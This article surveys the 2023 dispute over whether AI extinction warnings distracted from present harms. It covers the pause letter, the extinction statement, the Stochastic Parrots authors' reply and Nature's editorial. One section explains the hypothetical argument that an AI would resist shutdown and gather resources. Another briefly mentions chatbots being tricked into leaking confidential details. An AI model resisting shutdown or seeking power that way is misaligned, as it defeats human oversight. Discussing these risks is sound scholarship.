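# The 2023 op-eds that called AI extinction warnings a distraction

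## Present harms, extinction risk and the dispute before 2023

In 2023 several editorials and opinion pieces argued that warnings about human extinction from artificial intelligence (AI) distracted from harm AI systems were already causing. They were responding to two public documents. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, released a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The scientific journal *Nature* published one of the critical editorials that June.

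The distraction argument is the claim that discussing existential risk from AI takes attention or resources from present harms. A distraction op-ed is an editorial, opinion piece or public statement whose main point is that claim. "Op-ed" is a slightly loose term here, because some of the central texts are blog posts or statements that researchers posted on an institute's website. An article about biased hiring software, or one arguing that machines will never threaten humanity, counts only if it also says that worrying about extinction comes at the expense of something more urgent.

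### Two kinds of harm and the fields that study them

Present harms are those already traced to AI systems in use, such as biased decisions, exploited labour, surveillance and misinformation. In 2017 Facebook's translation software turned a Palestinian man's Arabic post, "good morning", into "hurt them" in English and "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) used the case to show how a reader who does not know the original language can miss an error in a fluent translation.

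Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its future, though the press in 2023 mostly used the term to mean extinction. The examples are necessarily hypothetical. In the best known, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, a machine's only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) explains the reasoning in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*. A machine could surpass people at the skills needed to gain power. Its intelligence does not determine its goal, which could be almost anything. Nearly any goal is easier to reach for a machine that stays switched on and gathers resources, which gives it a reason to resist people who would stop it. Häggström grants that nobody has proved the claim about goals, but thinks the support for it is strong enough that ignoring it would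 be foolish.

AI ethics usually refers to research on the social harms of AI systems and who is accountable for them. AI safety usually refers to research on preventing accidents, misuse and loss of control, often with a focus on catastrophic outcomes. Häggström, who places himself mostly on the safety side, calls the difference one of emphasis.

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, point out that reserving "safety" for extinction implies that biased policing software is not a safety issue for the people it harms. They also object to calling bias and discrimination "near-term", because those problems will last and because the term makes the people who study them sound short-sighted. "Long-term" has become less accurate too. Häggström notes that forecasts putting the decisive advances in AI decades away were common as late as 2021, but that by 2024 many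 put them less than ten years away.

Most published safety research is not about extinction either. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of 2,182 AI safety papers, counted 28 on catastrophic risk, or 1.3 per cent. That share depends on which papers are included as safety research, and it may not describe the field of 2022, since most of the field's growth is recent. The study still offers little comfort to critics on the ethics side, because the abstracts tended to describe what a model does, such as producing a forbidden output, and the share mentioning harm to people stayed near 11 per cent. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that narrowing the term to catastrophes from future systems would make work on present harms a lower priority, push experts on those harms out of policy discussions, and let developers talk about safety while resisting effective regulation.

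Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. It gives extinction special weight because extinction would prevent all later generations from existing, as well as killing everyone alive. Many longtermists belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. People can fear extinction from AI without being longtermists, particularly if they expect the danger within a decade.

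### What the argument has to assume

To conclude from AI's present harms that talk of extinction gets in the way of dealing with them, one must also assume that attention is zero-sum, meaning that attention given to one risk must be taken from another. Häggström describes how alarm about extinction might instead persuade the public that AI's effects on society matter in general, and how some of the new interest and money might reach AI ethics. Evidence is needed to tell which effect is larger.

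Someone can argue that extinction warnings are a distraction and still think existential risk deserves study. AlgorithmWatch, which works on present and near-future AI, takes roughly this position in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025). It says it takes long-term risks seriously but complains that superintelligence receives "outsized attention" while existing models already need governing. Many critics go further and regard extinction as fantasy, which makes their case simpler because any attention to it would be wasted. Much of the dispute is therefore about how likely extinction is, even where the participants appear to be arguing about press coverage.

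### Early versions, 2016 to 2019

In a 2016 *New York Times* op-ed, Kate Crawford, then a principal researcher at Microsoft, called fear of superintelligence, meaning a machine smarter than people across a wide range of tasks, "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Baum (2016), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quoted her as a representative of one of two groups into which AI experts had divided. He thought they did not have to choose between present and future risks. He saw preventing a military drone from killing civilians and preventing a stock-trading superintelligence from attacking people as the same kind of problem, because both involve stopping a machine from doing damage while it pursues its goal. He also thought governments that lacked the expertise to handle one would be unable to handle the other. In *Reconciliation Between Factions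 Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Baum called the two sides "presentist" and "futurist".

The following year, Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) made a similar plea in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, a two-page comment for *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They wrote that people who debate AI's effects often fall into two camps, one focused on the near future and the other on the distant future. They called the supposed gap a mistake and gave each camp a practical reason to read the other. People worried about the distant future should care how today's privacy and bias problems are handled, because the research directions, policies and collaborations begun in response could shape what happens with far more powerful systems. People working on immediate problems could use the other camp's forecasting and contingency planning. The comment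 does not measure whether attention to one set of problems reduces attention to the other, but it shows that the picture of two camps, and the complaint that the picture misleads, were in print four years before the open letters.

### Stochastic Parrots and the departures from Google

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", the 2021 paper that gave the ethics side its most famous phrase, discusses how big large language models should be and does not address extinction. These models are trained on huge quantities of text to predict which words come next, and they were growing fast. BERT, a Google model from 2019, had 340 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while Google's Switch-C in 2021 had 1.57 trillion. Bender and colleagues described four problems with this growth.

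Among other harms, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" warned of damage to the environment. It cited an estimate that training a single model, using an automated search for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. It added that the people worst affected by climate change seldom speak the languages companies build the models for.

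Another problem was the data, because text scraped from the internet over-represents the people who write most online. The developers of GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, gathered its training text by following links posted on Reddit, and a 2016 survey found that 67 per cent of Reddit's American users were men and 64 per cent were between 18 and 29. Models trained on such text repeat its prejudices. When a dataset is too large to document, nobody can trace where a prejudice came from or hold anyone to account for it.

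The paper argues that researchers were spending a lot of time getting large models to score well on tests of language understanding, at the expense of other approaches and of smaller, carefully chosen datasets. This complaint resembles the distraction argument in form, but the alleged distraction is the pursuit of size rather than extinction risk.

The remaining danger came from the models' fluency. On this account, a language model stitches together sequences of words according to how they combined in its training data, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". Readers supply the meaning, and may then believe or act on text for which nobody is responsible. Bender and colleagues gave two reasons to think the models understood nothing. First, experimenters had removed accidental clues from the tests and shown that the models had relied on them. This is evidence about the systems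 of the time and does not automatically apply to later ones. Second, they argued on theoretical grounds that text alone contains the form of language and not what it refers to. If sound, this argument would apply to a text-trained model of any size. Anyone who accepts it has some reason to doubt that such a model could plot against humanity, although the paper does not draw that conclusion.

Timnit Gebru was co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team when she helped write the paper. On 2 December 2020, while it was still a draft, she announced on Twitter that the company had forced her out. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) gives the account of Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI. Dean said the authors had allowed only a day for internal review, and that the draft ignored relevant research and "didn't meet our bar for publication". He also said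 Gebru had told Google she would resign unless it met certain conditions, which it would not do. According to Time magazine, she had refused a demand to take her name off the paper.

Gebru tweeted that Google had fired her over an email to an internal mailing list criticising the review of the paper and the company's lack of diversity. She later clarified, as reported in CNN Business' *Google is trying to end the controversy over its Ethical AI team*, that nobody had explicitly told her she was fired; Google had turned down her conditions and accepted her resignation at once. Gebru and Google agree on much of the sequence, but she says she was fired and Google says she resigned. More than 1,400 Google employees signed a letter of protest.

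Google fired Margaret Mitchell, who had founded the team and led it with Gebru, on 19 February 2021. It had locked her out of her corporate email in January. *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021), an Axios report, cited a source who said this happened after she searched company correspondence for evidence supporting Gebru's claim of discrimination. Google said she had committed several violations of its code of conduct and security policies, including removing confidential documents and other employees' private data. Mitchell told CNN Business that most of this was news to her. The paper appeared at a conference in March with "Shmargaret Shmitchell" as its fourth author. In the slides for a later talk with the same title, Bender (2021) listed Margaret Mitchell among her collaborators.

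The departures were unrelated to extinction risk, but they help explain the later bitterness. Bristow and colleagues describe the ethics side's grievance that researchers had suffered professionally for raising present harms, often at companies that later invested in preventing AI catastrophe, or at least professed concern about it.

### From Acemoglu's op-ed to ChatGPT

In July 2021 the economist Daron Acemoglu made the argument in a *Washington Post* op-ed. The blogger Scott Alexander quoted it at length in a hostile reply on Astral Codex Ten, *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*, objecting that present danger is not evidence against future danger. In the quoted passages Acemoglu tells readers to be afraid "not of what AI might become, but of what it is now". He cites lost jobs and state surveillance, including China's surveillance of the Uyghurs, and ends by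 urging readers to "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence". He briefly argues that progress had come in narrow tasks and involved nothing close to true reasoning. That judgement concerned the AI of 2021 and gave little basis for dismissing what might come later.

Acemoglu was more guarded in his academic writing. In *Harms of AI* (2021), he conceded that there was "no conclusive evidence suggesting that these costs are imminent or substantial" but argued for studying them before they became hard or impossible to reverse. People worried about extinction reason in much the same way, but he differed from them on the source of the harm. He located it in the use of AI to empower corporations and governments against workers and citizens, which he thought might require regulation.

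In a 2022 *Wired* essay, *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of "AI Safety"*, Gebru accused effective altruism of shaping the AI research agenda in a way that created a race to build harmful systems. On that view, the movement's idea of safety contributes to the harm as well as wasting attention. DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded after leaving Google, has since published the broader charge that the movement to build human-level AI uses the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

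By then outsiders could see the hostility. The journalist Kelsey Piper wrote in 2022 of two factions among people worried about AI. That November, Scott Aaronson, a quantum-computing researcher who had recently taken leave from the University of Texas at Austin to work on safety at OpenAI, admitted in a talk that a few months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant more or less the same thing. He had since learned that the two communities "despise each other", and he compared them to the rival liberation fronts in a Monty Python film. Häggström, who quotes the remark, finds it exaggerated but truer than he would like. He also came to think the hostility was more one-sided than the joke suggests, because the calls for the other side to be quiet came overwhelmingly from ethicists. There was also scorn from the safety side, where some feared, according to Bristow and colleagues,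 that dealing only with algorithmic harms might amount to rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*.

A couple of weeks after Aaronson's talk, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model, and became a household name. Crawford and Acemoglu had already written for newspapers, but their readers mostly knew advanced AI secondhand, and much of the rest of the dispute had taken place in specialist journals, conference papers and blogs. Now anyone with an internet connection could question a language model and form an opinion of it. The two sides' positions did not change that month, but warnings about where the technology might lead and complaints about what it was already doing could now reach readers far outside the field.

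## The March 2023 pause letter and the Stochastic Parrots authors' reply

The first of the two public warnings appeared two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4 in mid-March 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree to one quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules for advanced AI, and outside auditors would check whether developers followed them. Other AI research could continue.

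The letter also lists measures for developers and policymakers to work on in parallel. These include dedicated regulators, tracking of the most capable systems and large pools of computing power, watermarks that help people tell real media from synthetic, auditing and certification, legal liability for harm from AI, public funding for safety research, and institutions able to cope with economic and political disruption.

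Most of the letter's warnings are in four questions. Should people let machines flood public communication with propaganda and falsehood? Should they automate every job, even the satisfying ones? Should they build nonhuman minds that "might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us"? Should they risk losing control of civilisation? The letter does not use the word "extinction", though "replace us" has a similar meaning.

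### Dates, signatures and authorship

The letter is dated 22 March but became public on Tuesday 28 March. The Future of Life Institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that someone had shared the embargoed text on social media, and that people had maliciously added false names before the institute was ready to publish widely.

Counts of the signatures vary with the day and the source. *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*, on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, gave more than 1,100 on the Tuesday night. By Friday 31 March, Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* gave more than 1,800. A year later, Aguirre (2024) gave more than 30,000 in *The Pause Letter*, and the letter's own page has since shown 31,810. Two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), gave a much higher figure in *Why They're Worried*, of over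 50,000 in under two months. They do not explain it, and it might include names the institute never verified, so the institute's own count is safer.

Headlines about the letter's signatories focused on Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Fortune (2023) also listed the heads of two AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. The academics who signed included Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner; Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley; and Daron Acemoglu, who less than two years earlier had told *Washington Post* readers to stop worrying about evil super-intelligence.

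The institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting Bengio, Russell and the heads of several AI-focused organisations. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Reuters that Musk had no role in the drafting, although the Musk Foundation was a major donor. Tegmark later said the letter was meant to make people feel safe voicing such concerns. In MIT Technology Review's *Six months on from the pause letter* (2023), he said it had succeeded in this but complained that the companies were "still going full steam ahead".

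### The dispute over the citation

The letter opens by claiming that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can be profoundly dangerous to society and humanity, citing extensive research. A note to that sentence lists twelve works, starting with "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots." Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* pointed out that the paper was the letter's first citation, but it comes first because the list is alphabetical by author and the paper is listed under Bender.

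Timnit Gebru objected at once. According to eNCA's *Musk's AI letter is a 'hot mess' of hype, say critics*, she wrote on Twitter that the paper warns against exactly such inflated claims about AI. Tegmark defended the citation to Reuters, saying that citing people only means "we claim they're endorsing that sentence", not the whole letter. Even by that standard the citation fails, because the paper supports only half of the sentence. Bender and colleagues did describe serious risks to society, but the sentence also describes the systems as having human-competitive intelligence, which is hard to reconcile with calling them stochastic parrots.

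Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist at the University of Connecticut, also objected to how the letter used her work. She had argued that AI already in use could affect decisions about climate change, nuclear war and other existential threats. "AI does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks," she told Reuters. On her account, present harms can add to existential risk, so her position does not fit a division between the two. She still shared the critics' complaint about attention, saying that important non-existential risks did not get "Hollywood-level attention". Dan Hendrycks, whom the letter also cited, stood by it. His Center for AI Safety would publish the extinction statement two months later.

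### The reply of 31 March

Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published a joint reply on the Friday through Gebru's institute, DAIR (2023). They begin by agreeing with several of the letter's recommendations, but name only the one for provenance and watermarking systems, which record where a piece of media came from or mark it as synthetic. They say they proposed this themselves in 2021. They object that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadow such proposals and steer discussion towards the risks of imaginary digital minds.

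They then name three ongoing harms that they say the letter leaves out. Companies exploit workers and take data on a massive scale to make products that enrich a handful of firms. Synthetic media are multiplying, which reproduces existing oppression and endangers the supply of reliable information. Power is becoming concentrated in a few hands, which worsens social inequality.

The authors blame longtermism for the omission. They call it a "dangerous ideology" that ignores the actual harms of today's systems, and they associate the Future of Life Institute with a vision in which people become enhanced posthumans, colonise space and create trillions of digital people. Whatever the institute's staff believe, the letter does not rely on these ideas. It does not appeal to the moral weight of later generations, and its questions are about what may happen to people and institutions that exist now.

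Many of the signatories were not longtermists. Yoshua Bengio, the most prominent academic signatory, wrote in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* that he disagreed with much of what longtermists had written. He wanted to weigh every risk by its size and probability, and thought harm to people alive today should not be put aside, because it was much more tangible. One of his main reasons for signing was that powerful AI could concentrate power among a few people, companies or countries. The reply lists the same concern.

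Struckman and Kupiec found similar views among less famous signatories. They sent 143 emails to early signatories and received 37 contributions, speaking to 21 people directly. Almost nobody had much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter warn of. They talked about misinformation, people's attachment to chatbots, lost jobs, the concentration of power and damage to the environment. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" but signed because he saw the letter as technology leaders publicly admitting that AI was too important to leave to the free market. The students wrote their paper for a university course, without peer review, and only a minority of those they approached took part, so it can't be used to judge what most signatories thought. But it does show that Gebru, Bender, McMillan-Major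 and Mitchell, who wrote that they were "dismayed" at how many computing professionals had signed, were wrong if they took a signature as a sign of sympathy with longtermism.

The authors next argue that the letter's language, such as "powerful digital minds", exaggerates what automated systems can do and makes them sound like people. They say this leads readers to believe there is a sentient being behind the text, and so to trust ChatGPT's output too readily and hold the machine responsible instead of the people who built it. The point about trust is plausible but hard to apply here, since the letter says nobody can "understand, predict, or reliably control" these systems, which is unlikely to encourage trust. The point about responsibility is stronger, because the letter asks whether we should let machines flood our information channels without mentioning who builds and sells the machines.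 Elsewhere, though, the letter does blame laboratories for an out-of-control race. Popular Science reported that Bender accepted that description on Twitter but denied that anyone had made a digital mind or was making one.

The authors therefore want regulation that ensures people can always tell when they are looking at synthetic media. It would also require companies to document and disclose their training data and model designs, and hold them responsible for making their tools safe and for what those tools produce.

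DAIR agrees with the letter that decisions about AI "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". The authors add that academics enjoying an "AI summer" should not make them either, because most depend on Silicon Valley for money. They want the people AI affects most to have a say, including immigrants facing "digital border walls", women forced to wear particular clothing, workers traumatised by filtering the output of generative systems, artists whose work companies have taken, and gig workers who struggle to pay their bills.

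They also reject the letter's hope that a pause would give society "a chance to adapt". They argue that adapting means accepting a future that a few privileged people have chosen. In their view, the race to build larger systems results from decisions made for profit, which regulation can change, whereas a pause would only slow the race. This criticism is partly fair, but the letter also proposes regulators, audits and liability.

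A footnote to the reply objects to how the letter describes eugenics. The letter listed it alongside human cloning, altering the human germline, and research that makes pathogens more dangerous, as examples of technologies with "potentially catastrophic effects" that society had paused before. Gebru and her co-authors point out that eugenics is a real practice with a long record of harm that continues today. The slip has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, but it supported their suspicion that the letter's drafters were thinking more about hypothetical disasters than historical ones.

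### What the claim about attention adds

Distraction is only part of the reply's argument. The authors write that it is "dangerous to distract ourselves" with an imagined utopia or apocalypse, and that concern should go to exploitative practices instead. This assumes attention is zero-sum, and the reply offers no evidence that the letter was drawing attention away from those practices. The authors could hardly have had such evidence three days after the letter came out.

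The Stochastic Parrots authors' other claims could hold even if the letter was not a distraction. If it had doubled public interest in the pay of data workers, the Future of Life Institute might still hold an objectionable view of the future, exaggerated descriptions of chatbots might still mislead users, and companies would still owe the public an account of what they had built. Someone who expects AI to cause human extinction could consistently support every rule the authors propose. Much of their reply is a programme for holding companies to account, and the letter gave them an occasion to publish it.

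### Did the letter ignore present harms?

The reply says that the letter "addresses none of the ongoing harms". Taken literally, this is false. The letter asks about machine-made propaganda and recommends watermarking, a remedy for the flood of synthetic media that the reply lists among those harms. The reply praises that recommendation a few lines earlier. The letter also calls for liability for harm caused by AI and asks developers to make today's systems more accurate, transparent and trustworthy. Its remark about unelected tech leaders touches on concentrated power, though the letter suggests little that would reduce it.

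A narrower version of the charge holds up. The letter does not mention exploited workers, the taking of data, discrimination or surveillance. Its question about employment concerns the future loss of all jobs, not conditions in jobs AI has already changed. It presents the harms it does mention as choices we have yet to make. Its central demand was a pause only on training new systems, which would not have helped people already being hurt by existing products. The institute confirmed in its FAQs that the letter does not imply a ban on systems already on the market.

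In the same document, published on the day of the reply, the institute answered "Absolutely not" to the question of whether the letter meant it was unconcerned about present harms. It listed discrimination and bias, misinformation, concentrated economic power, effects on labour, weapons and environmental damage. It also cited its support for the European Union's AI Act and for American action against misleading claims about AI. It said that present harms and the dangers of more advanced systems "are not mutually exclusive challenges". Tegmark likewise told Reuters that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously.

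The Future of Life Institute's FAQs answer the accusation of indifference by discussing bias and discrimination, but the letter that thousands of people signed mentions neither. The institute also gave no more evidence that concern about current harms and concern about future ones can grow together than its critics gave that they compete. Its later publications were more explicit. Six months after the letter, the institute asked for a process to audit the "risks and biases" of powerful systems, and in October 2023 it issued a joint letter with Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group, about both current and future harms.

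### Other early critics

At the end of March, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published the most detailed of the early criticisms, *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. They agreed that misinformation, effects on labour, and safety are three of the main risks of AI, but argued that the pause letter focused on speculative versions of these risks and overlooked the versions already hurting people.

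On misinformation, they doubted that language models would set off a wave of propaganda, because falsehoods are harder to distribute than to write. They worried more about people relying on models that produce plausible statements whether or not they are true. The technology site CNET had drafted 77 financial advice articles with an automated tool and later found errors in 41 of them. On labour, they thought a model's results on a test designed for humans, such as the bar exam, were little evidence of whether it could do a lawyer's job. Meanwhile, image generators were using artists' work without payment, and workers who filtered toxic material for ChatGPT had earned less than two dollars an hour. On safety, they contrasted loss of control over civilisation with ordinary security failures. Users had already tricked nearly every released chatbot into revealing confidential details, and an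 attacker who hijacked a personal assistant built on such a model might steal data or shut down other systems.

Kapoor and Narayanan also explain how fear of the future could make present harms worse, a step that the Stochastic Parrots authors mostly leave out. Exaggerated danger gives companies a reason to keep their models secret. OpenAI had cited the risk of malicious use as one reason for disclosing so little about GPT-4. Secrecy then keeps academics from finding and fixing security flaws. Researchers could check this claim about incentives, and it does not require attention to be zero-sum. Kapoor and Narayanan also make the broader claim that "sci-fi worries have sucked up the oxygen and diverted resources" from pressing risks, but they give no figures for either. Narayanan went further on Twitter. Techdirt reported that he called the long-term concerns valid but said people had "repeatedly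 strategically deployed" them to divert attention. His post with Kapoor does not substantiate this accusation about motive.

Kapoor and Narayanan also argued that a pause treats AI like nuclear weapons or human cloning, even though language models cost far less to build and knowledge of how to build them had already spread. A compressed version of one of Meta's models, comparable to GPT-3, could run on a 2020 laptop. This shows how hard it is to recall a model once it is public, but it is a weaker objection to the pause, which applied to the very few companies able to train something beyond GPT-4. Falling costs would, however, have enlarged that group in time. Kapoor and Narayanan preferred to regulate each application under product safety and consumer protection law. They have since expanded this view into an account of AI as a "normal" technology comparable to electricity, which the Berkman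 Klein Center (2025) summarised.

Sasha Luccioni, a research scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, published her criticism in a *Wired* essay in April. She had also told the news site Motherboard, as quoted on the blog Birchtree, that the letter was "essentially misdirection". She wanted more transparency about training data and capabilities, and laws on where and when people may use language models. The Stochastic Parrots authors had not included such laws in their list. They concentrated on what builders should disclose and answer for, whereas a law on use could keep even a well-documented model out of a courtroom or a hospital. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group, made a related point in the institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause on training*, saying that a focus on long-term risks distracts from "the regulation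 and enforcement we need in the here and now". She also worried that Google and Microsoft would come to dominate the market.

By May, Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks had earned him the nickname "godfather of AI", had left Google and was warning publicly about where the technology was going. His warnings were harder to dismiss than a letter signed by Musk. In *No need to wait for the future*, Mittelstadt and Wachter, two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, responded to both Hinton and the pause letter. They urged readers to recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and wrote that dwelling on imagined catastrophes "diverts attention from real ethical dangers posed now by AI".

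In their comment, Brent Mittelstadt and Sandra Wachter make the distraction argument in its plainest form and openly base it on a forecast. They say that AI is not on a path to machines that surpass human intelligence, if such machines are possible at all, but they give no reasons. Without the forecast, their comment is open to the objection Scott Alexander had made to Acemoglu, because a recruitment program that favours men is no evidence about what a much more capable system would do.

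They also write more about the environment than the other critics do. They say that a medium-sized data centre uses an estimated 360,000 gallons of water a day for cooling, and that computing produces more emissions than aviation. Both claims cover far more than AI, and they acknowledge that nobody outside the companies can work out the true impact because the data are not public.

The critics disagreed about which harms were already present. Mittelstadt and Wachter list as a present danger that language models make misinformation cheaper to create and spread. The newsletter AI Snake Oil classes nearly the same thing, the automated production of disinformation, as speculative. Mittelstadt and Wachter's example fits the newsletter's view better than their own. Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, banned answers written by ChatGPT because they looked human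 and were usually wrong, a problem caused by careless use rather than propaganda. Cheap, plentiful falsehood was also the first concern raised in the pause letter.

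## The extinction statement, Nature's editorial and the op-eds of summer 2023

The second public warning of 2023, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, was a single sentence released on 30 May. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A short preamble mentions "a broad spectrum of important and urgent risks from AI" and explains that the sentence is meant to help people voice concern about the most severe of them. Neither explains how AI might cause extinction, how likely or how soon that is, or what anyone should do about it.

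The statement was deliberately short. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, wanted to unite experts who disagreed about particular dangers and remedies, and thought a long list of proposals "dilutes the message", as Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* for the *New York Times*. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had previously expressed such fears only in private.

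More than 350 people signed the statement. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio headed the list, followed closely by the chief executives of three leading AI companies, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The pause letter had attracted few signatures from the leading laboratories. Other signatories, including the environmental writer Bill McKibben and the climate scientist Alan Robock, had no obvious commercial interest in AI. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) pointed out that nobody from Meta's leadership had signed. Yann LeCun, who led AI research there and had shared a Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thought the warnings were overblown. According to the BBC's *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn*, he had tweeted that AI researchers mostly responded to prophecies of doom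 by "face palming".

### Why the signatures invited suspicion

The company heads were warning the public about something they were competing to build. Goudarzi (2023), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on the day of the statement, pointed out that AI is not a natural disaster like a tsunami and asked why anyone would release and keep improving a technology they feared so much. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023) reported that the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz had noted that the Center for AI Safety's funding was opaque and speculated that the campaign might be connected to executives' calls for regulation. Social media companies such as Facebook had earlier asked for regulation and then gained a say when legislators wrote it. The centre did not immediately answer the newspaper's question about its funders.

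The form of the statement made this worse, because a chief executive could sign it and keep training larger models, whereas the pause letter had asked AI companies to stop for a time. But a commercial motive cannot explain why climate scientists signed, or why Hinton did, since he had left Google that month to speak freely. It also doesn't settle whether the warning is correct, because a company can profit from saying something true.

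In a tweet that Goudarzi quotes, Emily Bender accused "AI bros" of screaming "Look a monster!" to distract everyone from data theft, wasted energy, bias and the pollution of the information ecosystem. Her version of the distraction argument alleges intent, which is much harder to establish than an effect. The Center for AI Safety had said in its press release that it was crucial to address the harm people around the world were already feeling from AI. Hendrycks told the BBC that present and future concerns "shouldn't be viewed antagonistically", because dealing with some of today's problems could help with later ones.

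The statement's supporters nevertheless wanted attention. *Statement on AI Extinction*, a forum post announcing the statement, expressed hope that it would move existential risk from AI further into the "overton window", the range of ideas people can respectably discuss. Critics could reasonably ask what would get less attention as a result.

### Nature's editorial

*Nature* published its editorial in late June under the headline "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), which later gave the distraction argument a formal structure, identifies two main complaints in the editorial. One is that talk of doomsday fuels a race among nations to develop AI. The editors argued that this race benefits technology companies by encouraging investment and weakening calls for regulation,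 and that it raises the risk of catastrophic conflict because it extends to AI-powered weapons. The other complaint is that a narrow group of executives and technologists was dominating the discussion of risks and regulation, to the exclusion of other perspectives. The editors concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", unlike serious discussion of actual risks and action to contain them (quoted in Price and Connelly, 2023, *Nature and the Machines*).

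The complaint about a race fits awkwardly with the headline, because a catastrophic war fought with AI weapons that nobody has yet built is also a hypothetical disaster, and the editors evidently thought it worth discussing. The complaint also assumes that frightening talk leads to national rivalry, and that rivalry leads to investment and weak regulation. Each step is possible, but ChatGPT's popularity could have drawn in the same money without any talk of extinction.

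The complaint about who dominates the debate is stronger. Public attention may or may not be zero-sum, but a Senate hearing or a meeting with a president has limited places. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had met President Biden and Vice President Harris in May to discuss regulation. If warning of extinction helps executives get such invitations, it could leave less room for people whom AI has already harmed, even if the public becomes more interested in every kind of AI risk. But the remedy would be to invite different people, some of whom might want to talk about extinction.

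The editors added *Nature*'s authority to opinions already in circulation. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a later version of the reply to the editorial, Huw Price notes that the editors had spoken to some of the academics who held those opinions. He also objects to how they treated the other side's motives, citing their comparison of the warnings to "a magician's sleight of hand".

### Price and Connelly's reply

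Price, a philosopher, is a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Matthew Connelly, a historian, was its director when they wrote their reply, dated 22 July. Both therefore had a professional interest in the subject the editors wanted people to stop discussing.

They thought it absurd to assume that people cannot worry about two things at once, "as though we had to stop walking to chew gum". They also argued that present and future risks are connected. If companies design algorithms that addict people to their devices and contribute to a mental health crisis, societies will be less able to deal with every other threat. Studying the newest systems can also reveal dangers that are already close, such as terrorists using language models to develop weapons of mass destruction.

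The remark about chewing gum dismisses the editors' concern too quickly. They could agree that a person can worry about both kinds of risk and still think that ministers with limited time, or funders with limited research budgets, have to choose between them. Price concedes in the later version that limited time and money force choices, but he sees this as a reason to study the two kinds of risk together, to avoid inefficient specialisation.

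Price and Connelly's more serious objection draws on the philosopher Heather Douglas, who observes that institutions set their standards of proof according to which mistake would be worse. An emergency department tests many healthy people with mild chest pain so that it rarely sends home someone who is having a heart attack, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go so that it rarely convicts an innocent one. Price and Connelly argue that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. They say they are not taking a side on whether AI will cause extinction, but they argue that *Nature* could not have had the expertise to rule it out with the certainty required, and that it was therefore "inappropriate and irresponsible" for an influential journal to dismiss it.

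Their main illustration is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had affected the O-rings, elastic seals in the booster rockets. Six months earlier, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, which supplied them, had warned managers of a catastrophe. The day before the launch, with temperatures forecast below freezing, he and four colleagues argued for hours that launching was too dangerous. Thiokol's managers at first recommended a delay. A NASA official replied that he was "appalled", and under this pressure the managers overruled their engineers.

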